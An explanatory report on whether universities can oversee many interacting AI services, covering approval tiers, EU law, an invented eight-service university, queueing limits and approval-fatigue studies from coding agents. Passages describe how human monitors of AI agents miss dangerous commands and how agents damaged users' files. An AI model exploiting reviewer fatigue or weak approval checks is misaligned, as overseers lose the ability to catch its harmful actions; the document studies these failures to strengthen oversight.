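# Can one institution oversee many interacting AI services?

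## What AI services does a university run, and who approves their decisions?

University staff make many routine decisions about people. They admit applicants, convert credits from other institutions, mark coursework, look into suspected cheating, award financial aid and decide which research proposals need a full ethics review. Many offices now use AI for part of this work, such as scoring applications, proposing marks or estimating how likely a student is to drop out. As a safeguard, a member of staff usually looks at the output and accepts or rejects it before it takes effect.

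That safeguard is easy to picture with one service and one reviewer, but harder when a university runs many services in different offices and some of them use other services' outputs.

An AI service here means any AI tool that an institution runs or buys for a task, from a model that scores essays to an agent that acts in the institution's records. An AI agent is a service that plans, acts through software tools, observes the result and repeats. In *Regulating AI Agents*, the legal scholars Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) define agents similarly, as systems that take actions independently in pursuit of complex goals, with only limited human oversight. The difference between agents and chatbots matters for review because an agent may have changed a student's record before anybody looks, whereas a chatbot's wrong sentence does no harm until somebody relies on it.

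### What the services do

*AI has moved into universities' engine room* (Smith, 2026) follows a student through a typical British university. An algorithm chooses who sees the university's advertisement. The online application system may filter and score applications. A chatbot answers questions at 11pm, and software checks essays for copied text and, increasingly, for AI-written text. A dashboard sorts students into low, medium and high risk, which may prompt a tutor to step in. The university is a composite and the article is an opinion piece, but there are examples of most of these steps at named institutions and companies.

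Much of the automation in admissions handles transcripts, the records of applicants' courses and grades from other institutions. Arizona State University automates transcript processing and uses AI to speed up admissions decisions, according to The EDU Ledger. The company EdVisorly sells AI for evaluating transcripts, awarding transfer credit and recalculating grade averages, and works with more than 100 institutions. Its founder told Kim (2026), in *3 Questions for EdVisorly's Manny Smith*, that one of them processed 120,000 transcripts in six weeks. If the vendor's figure is right, that institution processed about 4,000 transcripts per working day.

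Grading is more contested. Biranchi Poudyal of Charles Darwin University reports in *University AI updates need renewed academic approval* (Internet Policy Review, November 2026) that several Australian universities permit limited AI help with marking and feedback. Their rules differ a good deal.

Student support relies on chatbots and predictive models. Course-planning platforms such as AskOski at the University of California, Berkeley use past students' course histories to guide current students. Early-alert models estimate the risk that a student will fail or leave, and they produce the risk labels in Smith's account.

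Less has been published about AI in research offices. A brief on research administration by Ithaka S+R (2026) refers readers to a case study from Emory University and a practical guide from the University of Idaho.

### How many services?

The surveys give only a rough answer. In September 2025 the American association of registrars and admissions officers, AACRAO, surveyed its members about AI in academic operations, which include scheduling, curriculum management and reporting. Kilgore (2026), who calls the data exploratory, reports in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Academic Operations* that 11% of 167 institutions were using AI for this work and another 11% were putting it in place. Of those 38 institutions, 25 had generative AI for writing content, 22 had chatbots, 12 had AI-enhanced reporting, 12 had automated workflows and four had models that predict student success. That is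 75 answers from 38 institutions, or about two kinds of service each. Each institution probably has more services than that, because the survey left out grading and most of admissions, and one kind of service may cover several products.

Other surveys report much larger numbers because they measured something broader. Ellucian (2026), a company that sells software to universities, found institutional AI adoption at 66%, up from 49% a year earlier. EDUCAUSE, the American association for university technology, surveyed 1,960 people in autumn 2025 for *The Impact of AI on Work in Higher Education*. Of these respondents, 94% had used AI tools for work in the previous six months, including for drafting emails and summarising meetings. 54% had used them for eight or more types of task, and 56% had used tools their institution did not provide.

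All three surveys count people or institutions, and none reports how many AI services a university runs, possibly in part because universities do not know. Smith guesses that a vice-chancellor asked for a single list of every significant use of AI would respond with "a polite silence", because IT manages some systems, the registry manages others, and the purchasing office signs contracts for AI features that nobody has examined closely.

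Some institutions have begun to keep lists of their AI services. *The AI Observatory*, a University of Alberta register, lists tools that have passed security, privacy and teaching reviews, pilots still under way, and tools the university has dropped. At United States University, an American distance-learning university, the *Artificial Intelligence Policy* requires a governance committee to maintain an inventory of AI, a registry of approved tools and a register of risks. Such lists show a committee which services exist, but they show which services feed others only if the committee records those connections.

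### Two kinds of approval

When people say that a university has "approved" an AI service, they may mean tool approval or output approval. Tool approval is a decision, usually by a committee, that staff may use the service at all. Output approval is one person's decision to accept or reject a single result or action of the service. A committee might approve a tool once and revisit the decision every year or two. Output approval may happen thousands of times in one admissions season, and the people who give it are generally more junior than the committee members and have less time.

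Universities differ in who approves AI tools. In Kilgore's survey, the provost or chief academic officer had the main say at 36% of institutions and the head of IT at 29%, while 11% of respondents did not know who did. Asked about the procedure, 37% said AI tools go through the same process as any other tool. EDUCAUSE let respondents name more than one body, and 59% named institution-wide leadership, 53% named IT, and 38% named a dedicated AI governance unit or committee. At Drexel University, staff from legal, privacy, IT, information security and purchasing review the contracts with AI vendors, according to the magazine EdTech (2026).

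Many institutions are still writing formal AI rules. In a 2026 survey by the consultancy Tyton Partners, as summarised by the software company D2L, 32% of institutions had an institution-wide AI policy and 55% were working on one. A binding policy of May 2026 gives the 64 campuses of the State University of New York (SUNY) until 31 December 2026, with a possible two-month extension, to set AI guidelines with stricter oversight for higher-risk systems. EdTech's *What SUNY's Systemwide AI Policy Means for Public University IT Leaders* (2026) describes technology leaders at other public universities as treating the policy as an early sign of what others will expect of them.

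Some rules connect the two kinds of approval. In June 2026 the University of St. Thomas in Minnesota published a scheme that sorts AI tools by what they are able to do. University of St. Thomas' *University Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tiers* (2026) sets out four tiers:

| Tier | What the AI can do | Human approval of its work | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Informational | Generate content and answer questions, with no authority to act in systems | Read-only use and recommendations | Light |
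| 2. Assisted enterprise | Recommend and assist inside the university's main platforms, with limited automation | Required; the AI recommends | Control of access to information |
| 3. Agentic operational | Carry out workflows, use tools and act with full or partial autonomy | Required, with limited autonomous actions | Control of actions |
| 4. Autonomous institutional | Coordinate work across several systems or agents, and make or trigger operational decisions | Autonomous actions | Control of actions, plus executive review |

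Higher tiers require more approval of the tool and less of its outputs. At the top tier, senior leaders examine the tool, which may then act without a person approving each step. A tool changes tier when somebody switches on new capabilities, which is sensible because the same product can be harmless in one configuration and powerful in another. But each tool is classified separately. The scheme covers coordination between systems only at tier 4, where a single tool does the coordinating. It has no tier for several modest tools in tiers 1 and 2 that happen to use one another's results.

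United States University's policy keeps the two approvals separate: "Approval of a tool does not authorize every use". Any use that touches grading, admissions, financial aid or student conduct counts as high-impact unless the committee documents otherwise, and a person must have final authority over it. An agent that can change records or send messages needs explicit approval for each range of actions. To approve an output in a high-impact decision, the reviewer must look at the relevant source information, consider context the model did not have, and have the power to override the recommendation. In grading, the lecturer must read the student's work and make the final judgment.

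Melbourne and Sydney universities have different rules on using AI for grading. Poudyal reports that Melbourne lets academic staff use AI to evaluate students' work if they review its output and remain responsible for the judgment. Sydney prohibits AI-driven marks and grades in summative assessment, which counts towards a final result, but allows approved AI in formative assessment and feedback, which are meant to help students learn. Melbourne's rule depends on how well lecturers review the AI's output. Sydney avoids that problem for final marks, since there should be no AI marks to approve, but it gives up whatever time AI would have saved on the marking done under the most pressure. *AI governance is a duty of care, not a branding exercise* (Elzerman, 2026) is closer to Melbourne's position. It includes automated grading *without review* in its suggested high-risk category and calls for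 documented human oversight of feedback given with AI support.

Poudyal describes a hypothetical university that approves a tool to help lecturers prepare feedback. A later update lets the tool also propose grades and upload them. The lecturer still gives output approval by clicking "Confirm" each time, but nobody has given tool approval for grading.

At other universities, it is unclear whether anyone is responsible for approving AI outputs. *The Due Process Deficit* (Teleki, Choi and colleagues, 2026), an audit of AI governance at American universities, describes students who face a misconduct charge because an AI detector flagged their work. These students have no published guidance on who can review the finding, how to appeal, or whether a person has to take part in the decision.

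### What the law requires of the reviewer

The European Union sets the most detailed legal duties. Its AI Act of 2024 places the heaviest obligations on "high-risk" systems, and Annex III lists four such uses in education: deciding admission or assigning people to institutions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing the level of education a person will receive or can access, and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests (text reproduced in Media & Learning, 2026). Some systems with these purposes are not classed as high-risk because they perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but this exception does not cover systems that profile individuals.

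Two articles deal with the human overseer. One of them, the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the provider, usually the company that makes the system, to build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong.

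The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of the deployer, the institution that uses the system, which here is the university. The university must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, and if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the regulator. It must also keep the automatic logs for at least six months and tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them.

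Neither article limits how many outputs one person may oversee or sets a minimum time for looking at each. Article 14 requires two people to confirm a result separately, but only for remote biometric identification. One overseer is enough for an admissions score or a proposed grade.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in June 2026 the EU's member states gave final approval to an amending law that moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which include the education uses, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Some universities may have longer. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives 2 August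 2030 as the final date for older systems intended for public authorities, which could include many public universities.

An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by national or EU law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand that a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

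The word "solely" gives universities a reason to keep a person in the process but leaves open how much that person has to do. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, which concerned credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By analogy, an admissions office that nearly always follows its software's score may have trouble showing that its officers make the decisions, although no court has settled that for universities.

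Gardhouse and colleagues see a deeper problem with the AI Act. They argue that AI agents strain three assumptions behind its rules: that one can draw a boundary around a system when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that responsibility divides cleanly between provider and deployer. The first assumption is already doubtful for much simpler services if they use one another's outputs.

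### An invented university with eight services

Eastmere University is a fictional example, and everything that happens there is invented. It is a mid-sized public university in an EU country that runs eight AI services. Seven resemble services that universities already use or that companies sell to them. The eighth, a pre-screener for research-ethics applications, is plausible but not modeled on a known deployment. Eastmere's AI committee reviewed the services one at a time over three years and approved each one.

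| Service | What it produces | Which other services' outputs it uses | Who approves the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript evaluator | A standard record of an applicant's earlier courses, credits and grades | None | Credit officer in the registry |
| AI-text detector | A score for how likely it is that AI wrote a text | None | Academic-integrity officer |
| Application reader | A score and summary for each application | Transcript evaluator, AI-text detector | Admissions officer |
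| Grading assistant | A proposed mark and feedback | AI-text detector | Course lecturer |
| Early-alert model | A risk level for each student | Application reader, grading assistant, advising chatbot, financial-aid agent | Student-success adviser |
| Advising chatbot | Answers, and proposed changes to a student's course plan | Transcript evaluator, early-alert model | Academic adviser, for changes to the plan |
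| Financial-aid agent | Document requests, draft awards and holds on payments | Transcript evaluator, early-alert model, advising chatbot | Financial-aid officer, for awards and holds |
| Research-ethics pre-screener | A recommendation for quick or full ethics review | AI-text detector | Secretary of the ethics committee |

The third column lists 13 handoffs, in which one service passes information or a task to another. The AI-text detector and the transcript evaluator use nothing from the other services, but each supplies three of them. The early-alert model uses results from four. Some handoffs form loops. The early-alert model's risk level affects what the chatbot suggests to a student, and the record of their conversations is then used to calculate the next risk level. The financial-aid agent also uses the risk level, and a hold it places on a payment then counts as a sign of risk.

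EU law would treat the eight services differently. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training*, a collection of draft examples, classifies systems as high-risk if they evaluate applications, propose grades for work that counts, or determine eligibility for scholarships. That covers Eastmere's application reader, its grading assistant and very probably its financial-aid agent. The transcript evaluator might qualify for an exception if it only extracts and organises data. A tool that checks homework for plagiarism against a database falls outside the list of high-risk uses because it does not monitor students during a test, and the same reasoning may well apply to the AI-text detector. A chatbot that gives general information on admissions is also outside the list, but Eastmere's chatbot differs from that example because it draws on a student's personal risk level. None of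 the examples closely matches the early-alert model, and research ethics is not among the four listed uses.

So a service that is probably outside the high-risk rules supplies a score to two services inside them. The Commission's examples leave some room to argue that the first service is high-risk too. In one, a learning assistant that gives students feedback counts as high-risk because teachers also rely on its reports when they decide final grades, which suggests that the later use of an output can change the classification. Even then, a regulator would be classifying one system by its intended purpose. Nobody placed the combination of all eight services on the market as a system, and it has no provider.

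Eastmere's approvers are in a similar position. Suppose a lecturer confirms a low mark that the grading assistant proposed for an essay. The early-alert model uses the mark and raises the student's risk level, and the student-success adviser accepts the new level. The chatbot then proposes a lighter course load, and an academic adviser agrees. The financial-aid agent drafts a smaller award to match the lighter load, and an aid officer signs it. All four people may have done their own jobs properly, but the aid officer has probably never seen the essay that led to the smaller award.

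Each of the eight services has an approver, and the committee approved all eight. This leaves open whether anyone at Eastmere oversees the services in combination.

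## How many approvals can reviewers give before they stop checking?

Suppose that in a busy week Eastmere's services produce 6,000 items that need a person's approval, and that a proper review takes four minutes, for a total of 400 hours. Eastmere has three reviewers, each with 36 hours a week for reviewing. That gives them 108 hours in total, or about 65 seconds per item. Eastmere would need 12 reviewers to give every item four minutes.

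Most adults read around 240 words a minute, so a reviewer reads roughly 260 words in 65 seconds. That may be enough time to read the grading assistant's feedback, but not the essay. At that pace, nobody could follow United States University's rule about looking at the source information for a source longer than a page.

If the three reviewers instead spent four minutes on each item, they would finish 1,620 and leave 4,380 for the following week, when another 6,000 would arrive.

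### Queues near capacity

Delays start well before the work exceeds the available hours. Queueing theory has a standard formula for one reviewer who takes cases in turn:

W = 1/(μ − λ)

Here λ is the average number of cases that arrive per hour, μ is the average number the reviewer can complete per hour, and W is the average number of hours a case spends waiting and being reviewed. The formula assumes that cases arrive at random, that review times follow an exponential distribution (many short reviews and a few long ones), and that λ is smaller than μ.

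Suppose a reviewer can complete 10 cases an hour. If eight arrive each hour, a case takes half an hour on average from arrival to completion. If 9.5 arrive, it takes two hours, so 19% more work makes the average time four times as long. At 9.9 arrivals an hour, the average reaches ten hours. Delays grow this quickly because cases come in bunches and a busier reviewer has less free time to catch up. With eight arrivals an hour, the reviewer is free a fifth of the time, and with 9.5 only a twentieth.

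Once requests arrive as fast as reviewers can handle them, the formula stops applying and the backlog keeps growing. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), examines failures that include oversight reaching capacity before people can intervene.

Reviewers have deadlines, and the easiest way to meet them is to review faster. A reviewer who cuts the average review from six minutes to four raises capacity from 10 cases an hour to 15. If 9.5 cases arrive each hour, the average time a case spends in the system falls from two hours to 11 minutes. A manager who tracks only waiting times would see a large improvement.

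### Overloaded reviewers in universities

The clearest account of an overloaded university office comes from Australian Catholic University (ACU). *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) cites internal documents that record nearly 6,000 alleged cases of misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. ACU says these figures are "substantially overstated". It told one student that ten weeks was within the time allowed for handling a case, citing high volumes of referrals and too few staff. ACU took six months to clear a nursing student, whose transcript read "results withheld" while she was applying for graduate jobs.

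ACU's checks may have become less thorough as well as slower. Emails and documents indicate that it regularly relied on an AI-text detector's report alone, although the university says it immediately dismissed any case with no other evidence. About a quarter of all referrals were dismissed. ACU stopped using the detector in March 2025.

The academic integrity office at Toronto Metropolitan University confirms that cases of unauthorised AI use have increased. *Increased academic misconduct cases attributed to AI use* (Randfield, 2026) reports that the students' union has also noticed longer processing times. About 120 of the roughly 400 consultations the union's advocacy office held between May and December 2025 concerned misconduct. The university's ombudsperson also found that some instructors penalised students without reporting their suspicions to the integrity office, so those students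 lost the office's review.

For this reason, case counts are a poor measure of workload. The University of New South Wales recorded 2,274 conduct cases in 2024, 43% more than the year before. Most of the increase was low-level plagiarism and poor scholarship, and the university thinks better detection and recording probably explain it. Reported breaches fell at the University of Sydney, but its integrity office suspects that staff miss or do not report many breaches. The Daily Campus's *How much cheating and AI misuse goes on at UConn Storrs?* (2026) reports that misconduct investigations at the University of Connecticut are falling while AI cases rise.

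Admissions offices have better figures on reviewing time. Virginia Tech (2025) received 57,622 first-year applications for autumn 2025, 10.2% more than a year earlier and its fifth record in a row. Each applicant writes four short essays, and until 2025 two people scored every essay. *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it* (Gecker, 2025) reports that readers spend an average of two minutes on an essay, and that even with 200 readers the university was sending out decisions later and later. At that speed, reading about 230,000 essays once takes some 7,700 hours. If 200 people split the work of reading every essay twice, each person spends about 77 hours.

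Virginia Tech has replaced one of its two essay readers with an AI model. A person still scores every essay, and a second person steps in if the two scores differ by more than two points on a 12-point scale. The university expects to save at least 8,000 hours, which fits the calculation. Unlike a reviewer who only approves outputs, the remaining reader has to produce a score. Medical schools face a similar load with more senior staff. A study at New York University's Grossman School of Medicine put manual screening at more than 6,000 hours of faculty time a year, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC).

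In the Saskatchewan Health Authority's *REO and REB Survey Report* (2026), the 53 researchers surveyed were largely happy with the research ethics office's expertise but said turnaround time was a problem. In a survey by Safer Care Victoria, a health agency in the Australian state of Victoria, researchers complained of unpredictable timelines and the teams that run ethics reviews complained of rising demand. The University of Auckland began publishing processing times in its *Service level report* after researchers asked for better information about them.

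British health research reviews, by contrast, got faster as applications rose. The Health Research Authority's *Research applications in the UK reviewed faster than ever in 2025* (2026) records 3.1% more applications than in 2024, yet reviews of commercially sponsored studies took 29 days, less than half the 60-day target. The committees probably had spare capacity, because the number of applications that received a final opinion had fallen by 26% between 2018 and 2024, according to the Health Research Authority's *Research Ethics Committee review*. As the queue formula predicts, a small increase in applications does little harm when reviewers are well below capacity.

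AI can also add to a reviewer's work from outside the institution. The law firm Choate's *Managing Research Integrity Workstreams and Constituencies in the AI Era* (2026) warns research-integrity offices that AI screening tools make it easy to lodge many complaints in a short time. Slow investigations have other causes too. In Times Higher Education's *Go-slow internal research fraud probes 'avoid external scrutiny'* (2025), the campaigner David Vaux accuses Australian universities of dragging out fraud cases to protect their reputations.

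These sources count cases, hours and days, but none measured how carefully reviewers looked at each case. The best evidence on that comes from software.

### Approval fatigue among programmers

Programmers now approve very large numbers of AI outputs. A coding agent asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file, and another person may review the finished code. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* and found that 15 ask users to approve individual actions. They estimate that one request, such as reorganising a program's login code, can trigger dozens of approval prompts.

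Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention as approval requests repeat. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners describe becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when rushed. Frequent approvals may therefore reflect habit or deadlines more than trust in the agent.

Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems that agents caused with users' files. Inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 the prompt did not contain enough information for a sensible decision. For example, a prompt to run a file called setup.py looks routine but doesn't show what the code will do. The reports cover only cases that went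 wrong, so they can't be used to estimate the risk of an average approval.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found a slower change in formal code review. It followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written changes to public software projects, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. When the researchers grouped reviews into tenths by the reviewer's experience, the rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last, while comments on the code fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79. The median wait between submission and review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5.

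Reviewers may have approved more because the AI agents had improved. Yu and colleagues could not rule this out because they had no direct measure of code quality, and all four main agents received updates during the period. But approval rates followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date. The proposed changes did not become noticeably smaller, and approval of human-written code fell in the same projects. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. Yu and colleagues conclude that habit under a growing workload fits this pattern better than justified trust alone. A growing backlog would also explain the longer waits.

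Reviewers varied a good deal around the average. 52% became more approving, 28% became less so, and 20% did not change. Even among the most experienced tenth of reviews, fewer than half ended in approval. Code review over several months, with a median of 17 reviews per person, seems to wear attention down much more slowly than a stream of permission prompts in one sitting.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

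The largest direct test of prompt approval comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a controlled experiment in which 1,053 professional testers, recruited and paid by a research vendor, worked on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered.

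Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its classifier, a separate AI model that judges whether an action should go ahead.

| Result for the dangerous command | Commands | Share of 1,053 |
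|---|---|---|
| The tester caught it | 143 | 13.6% |
| The classifier caught it | 937 | 89.0% |
| Only the classifier caught it | 800 | 76.0% |
| Only the tester caught it | 6 | 0.6% |
| Neither caught it | 110 | 10.4% |

The last row follows from Anthropic's other figures. The miss rate, the share of dangerous cases that a check lets through, was 86.4% for the testers and 11% for the classifier. Using the testers' judgment along with the classifier's would have caught 943 commands instead of 937.

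Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and Anthropic does not report whether it chose at random when the command appeared.

The early figure of 17% is in some ways more worrying than the later 5%. Fatigue can explain the fall, but testers missed about five in six commands before they had much time to tire. They may have expected every prompt to be safe, read too little of it, or not understood the command. Some may also have trusted the agent's judgment over their own, which is a problem even when reviewing a single recommendation.

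These numbers may not apply directly to a university. Anthropic sells the product and published the results to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The task was coding. The testers had no projects of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than a programmer who could lose a week's work, or an admissions officer who has met the applicant. They may also have been more careful because they knew somebody was evaluating them. Anthropic does not report the experiment's false-alarm rate, the share of safe commands that either check would have stopped. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

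### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in real use. Its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Such a rate does not prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 97 of 100 commands if 97 were harmless. The rate looks suspicious because testers in the experiment also approved most of the plainly dangerous commands.

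Users' settings suggest that many would rather not see approval prompts. Sixty-two percent of users have at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

The same users behave differently when Claude Code shows them a plan for the whole task, rejecting 39% of plans. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, may help to explain why. It found that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. They can compare a plan with what they wanted, but few have a view about the individual commands that carry it out.

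A user may reject a plan because they changed their mind, so a rejection doesn't always mean they caught an error. Still, the contrast suggests that a reviewer's attention depends on what they have to decide as well as how often. A student-success adviser at Eastmere who sees a student's whole file and has to choose a response will probably check more carefully than one who confirms a risk level forty times in a morning.

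### Why reviewers miss rare errors

Psychologists have long studied how hard it is to find rare targets, mostly with images. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects on a cluttered background, a task similar to searching luggage X-rays. When half of the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When one image in a hundred did, they missed 30%, even though the tools were no harder to see.

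For example, suppose that 60 of Eastmere's 6,000 weekly items, or 1%, contain a serious error, and that something looks odd to the reviewer in 80% of the faulty items and 10% of the sound ones. The reviewer will then notice something odd in 48 faulty items and 594 sound ones. About 12 times out of 13, following up an odd detail will reveal no serious error, and each attempt takes time the reviewer does not have. If half of the items were faulty, an odd detail would indicate a serious error about 89% of the time.

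A reviewer in the first situation reasonably learns to demand stronger evidence before blocking an item and to stop looking for problems sooner. Both habits save time on sound items but cause the reviewer to miss more of the faulty ones. This effect should grow as an AI service improves, because its errors become rarer. There will be fewer errors in total, but the reviewer will let a larger share of them through.

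Hospitals have had a related problem with software that warns doctors about drug interactions, allergies and doses. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), a review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Many of these overrides were correct, because the alert did not matter for that patient. But a doctor who has dismissed twenty irrelevant alerts may dismiss the next one even if it matters.

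It is less clear that the number of decisions itself causes the problem. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that primary-care clinicians' acceptance of reminders fell by 30% with each additional reminder in a visit, and fell further when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. But they found no evidence that workload itself mattered, or that clinicians grew tired of a newly introduced alert over time. If approvals work the same way, removing repeated and uninformative requests may help more than shortening the working day.

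Wang and colleagues draw a similar comparison with web browsers, whose users click past more than 90% of warnings about insecure connections. All of these comparisons have limits. Judging whether a proposed mark is fair requires reading and argument, while searching a picture for a tool takes a few seconds. The effect of rarity probably carries over to approving admissions scores or ethics recommendations, but its size may be quite different.

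### A model in which more review is less safe

If each additional request uses some of a reviewer's attention, sending every case to a person might let more errors through than sending only some. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) works this out with a simple model.

The model has an AI agent that proposes actions, and a guard, which is software that gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold run automatically. The guard escalates the rest, which means that it sends them to a person. Turan assumes that the person's reliability depends on the number of cases already reviewed:

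r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − s × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of reviews so far, C is the reviewer's capacity, s is the rate of decline, and r(ℓ) is the probability of catching a dangerous action at that point. Turan sets s at 0.02 and r_min, the lowest possible reliability, at 0.2. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each review, reaching 50% at the 50th review and the 20% floor at the 65th.

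A dangerous action can get through if the guard lets it run, or if the guard escalates it and the tired reviewer approves it. Lowering the escalation threshold reduces the first kind of miss but increases the second. Turan ran the model on 125 agent actions, 83 of which required approval or blocking, to find the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the guard escalates everything |
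|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

For all three capacities, escalating everything was worse than escalating about two thirds to three quarters. A larger capacity helped a good deal and made it sensible to escalate slightly more.

Turan acknowledges assuming the fatigue curve without measuring it, and the result follows from that curve. Anthropic's experiment supports some decline, since the testers' catch rate fell by about 70% between the early prompts and those after the 50th. But two points cannot establish the curve's shape, and the testers' catch rate began at 17%, whereas Turan's reviewer starts at 100%. The formula also has no term for rest, so a modeled reviewer is as tired after a night off as before it.

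The result also depends on the guard being better than chance. If the guard picked actions at random, each extra review would catch at least one dangerous action in five, and escalating everything would be safest. Escalating less helps only because the guard removes more safe actions than dangerous ones from the reviewer's queue. Turan's guard was weak on these deliberately hard cases, which is partly why so many dangerous actions got through even at the best setting. The labels came from one person, and when three AI-simulated reviewers labelled the same actions, they agreed only moderately on what counted as risky.

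The model shows that requiring a person to approve every output can reduce safety if reviewers tire quickly enough and there is a reasonably good way to pick out the safe items. It does not establish that Eastmere should escalate 64% of its items.

### Experienced users who watch instead of approving

Some people who approve fewer steps still pay attention. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises an Anthropic analysis of how people's use of Claude Code changes with experience. New users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions. After roughly 750 sessions, the share is above 40%. Over the same range, users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, up from 5%.

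Anthropic interprets this as a change of method. Beginners approve each step and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they set limits before the agent starts, work out a plan with it, watch it while it runs and review the result. These findings suggest that approval rates for single steps leave out much of what people do to control an agent.

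This is a fair objection to treating 97% approval as proof that oversight has collapsed, but interruptions are not a good measure of safety either. In the same Anthropic analysis, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical information or corrections, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some happened because the user wanted to do the next step. The figures also do not show how many dangerous actions the experienced users caught. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and that some treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. Twelve of the 17 developers in the study worked at the same large technology company.

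Few university reviewers could currently adopt this method. Programmers watch one agent do a task they chose, and can often undo the result. An admissions officer receives hundreds of finished applicant scores without seeing the service at work. At Eastmere, the financial-aid officer could interrupt a draft award only by opening the student's file and checking how the agent reached it, but has no time for that review.

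### Caps on a reviewer's load

The EU's AI Act does not cap how many items one person may review in an hour, a day or a sitting, but some other fields where errors are rare and serious do have caps. US federal rules allow a laboratory technician to check at most 100 Pap smear slides for signs of cancer in 24 hours, over at least eight hours of work, and forbid laboratories from treating that maximum as a target. EU aviation rules say that airport staff should not normally look at X-ray images for more than 20 minutes without a break of at least ten minutes.

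For code review, Yu and colleagues suggest looser measures, which they did not test. Teams could rotate reviewers so that nobody handles too large a share of the AI's work. They could have a second person look at the work of a reviewer who has approved a long run of changes without an objection. They could also show reviewers how their own approval rates have changed, alongside the defects that appeared later.

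Eastmere could calculate a cap from how long a proper review takes. At four minutes per item, a reviewer can complete 15 an hour. A cap of 12 an hour leaves a fifth of the reviewer's time free, and the queue formula then gives an average of 20 minutes per item, including both waiting and review. Over 36 hours, each reviewer could handle 432 items, or 1,296 for all three. Eastmere would need 11 more reviewers to handle the other 4,704 items. Otherwise, those items would have to wait or go through without a person's approval.

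Universities may dislike each of these choices, but without a cap they still make one of them when they let reviewers spend 65 seconds on an item and record the result as human approval. With a cap, somebody at least has to decide what happens to the items above it. Making them wait can cause harm, as the nursing student at ACU found. If the university lets them through, it needs a good way to choose which items a person still sees, because choosing at random would miss problems that even a tired reviewer might have caught.

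A cap on the number of items does not ensure that reviewers spend enough time on each one. A reviewer could approve a full day's quota in a morning. A minimum time per item would prevent that but would not ensure that reviewers read the items, so an institution would still need to test whether they catch errors, for example by adding items with known errors to the queue.

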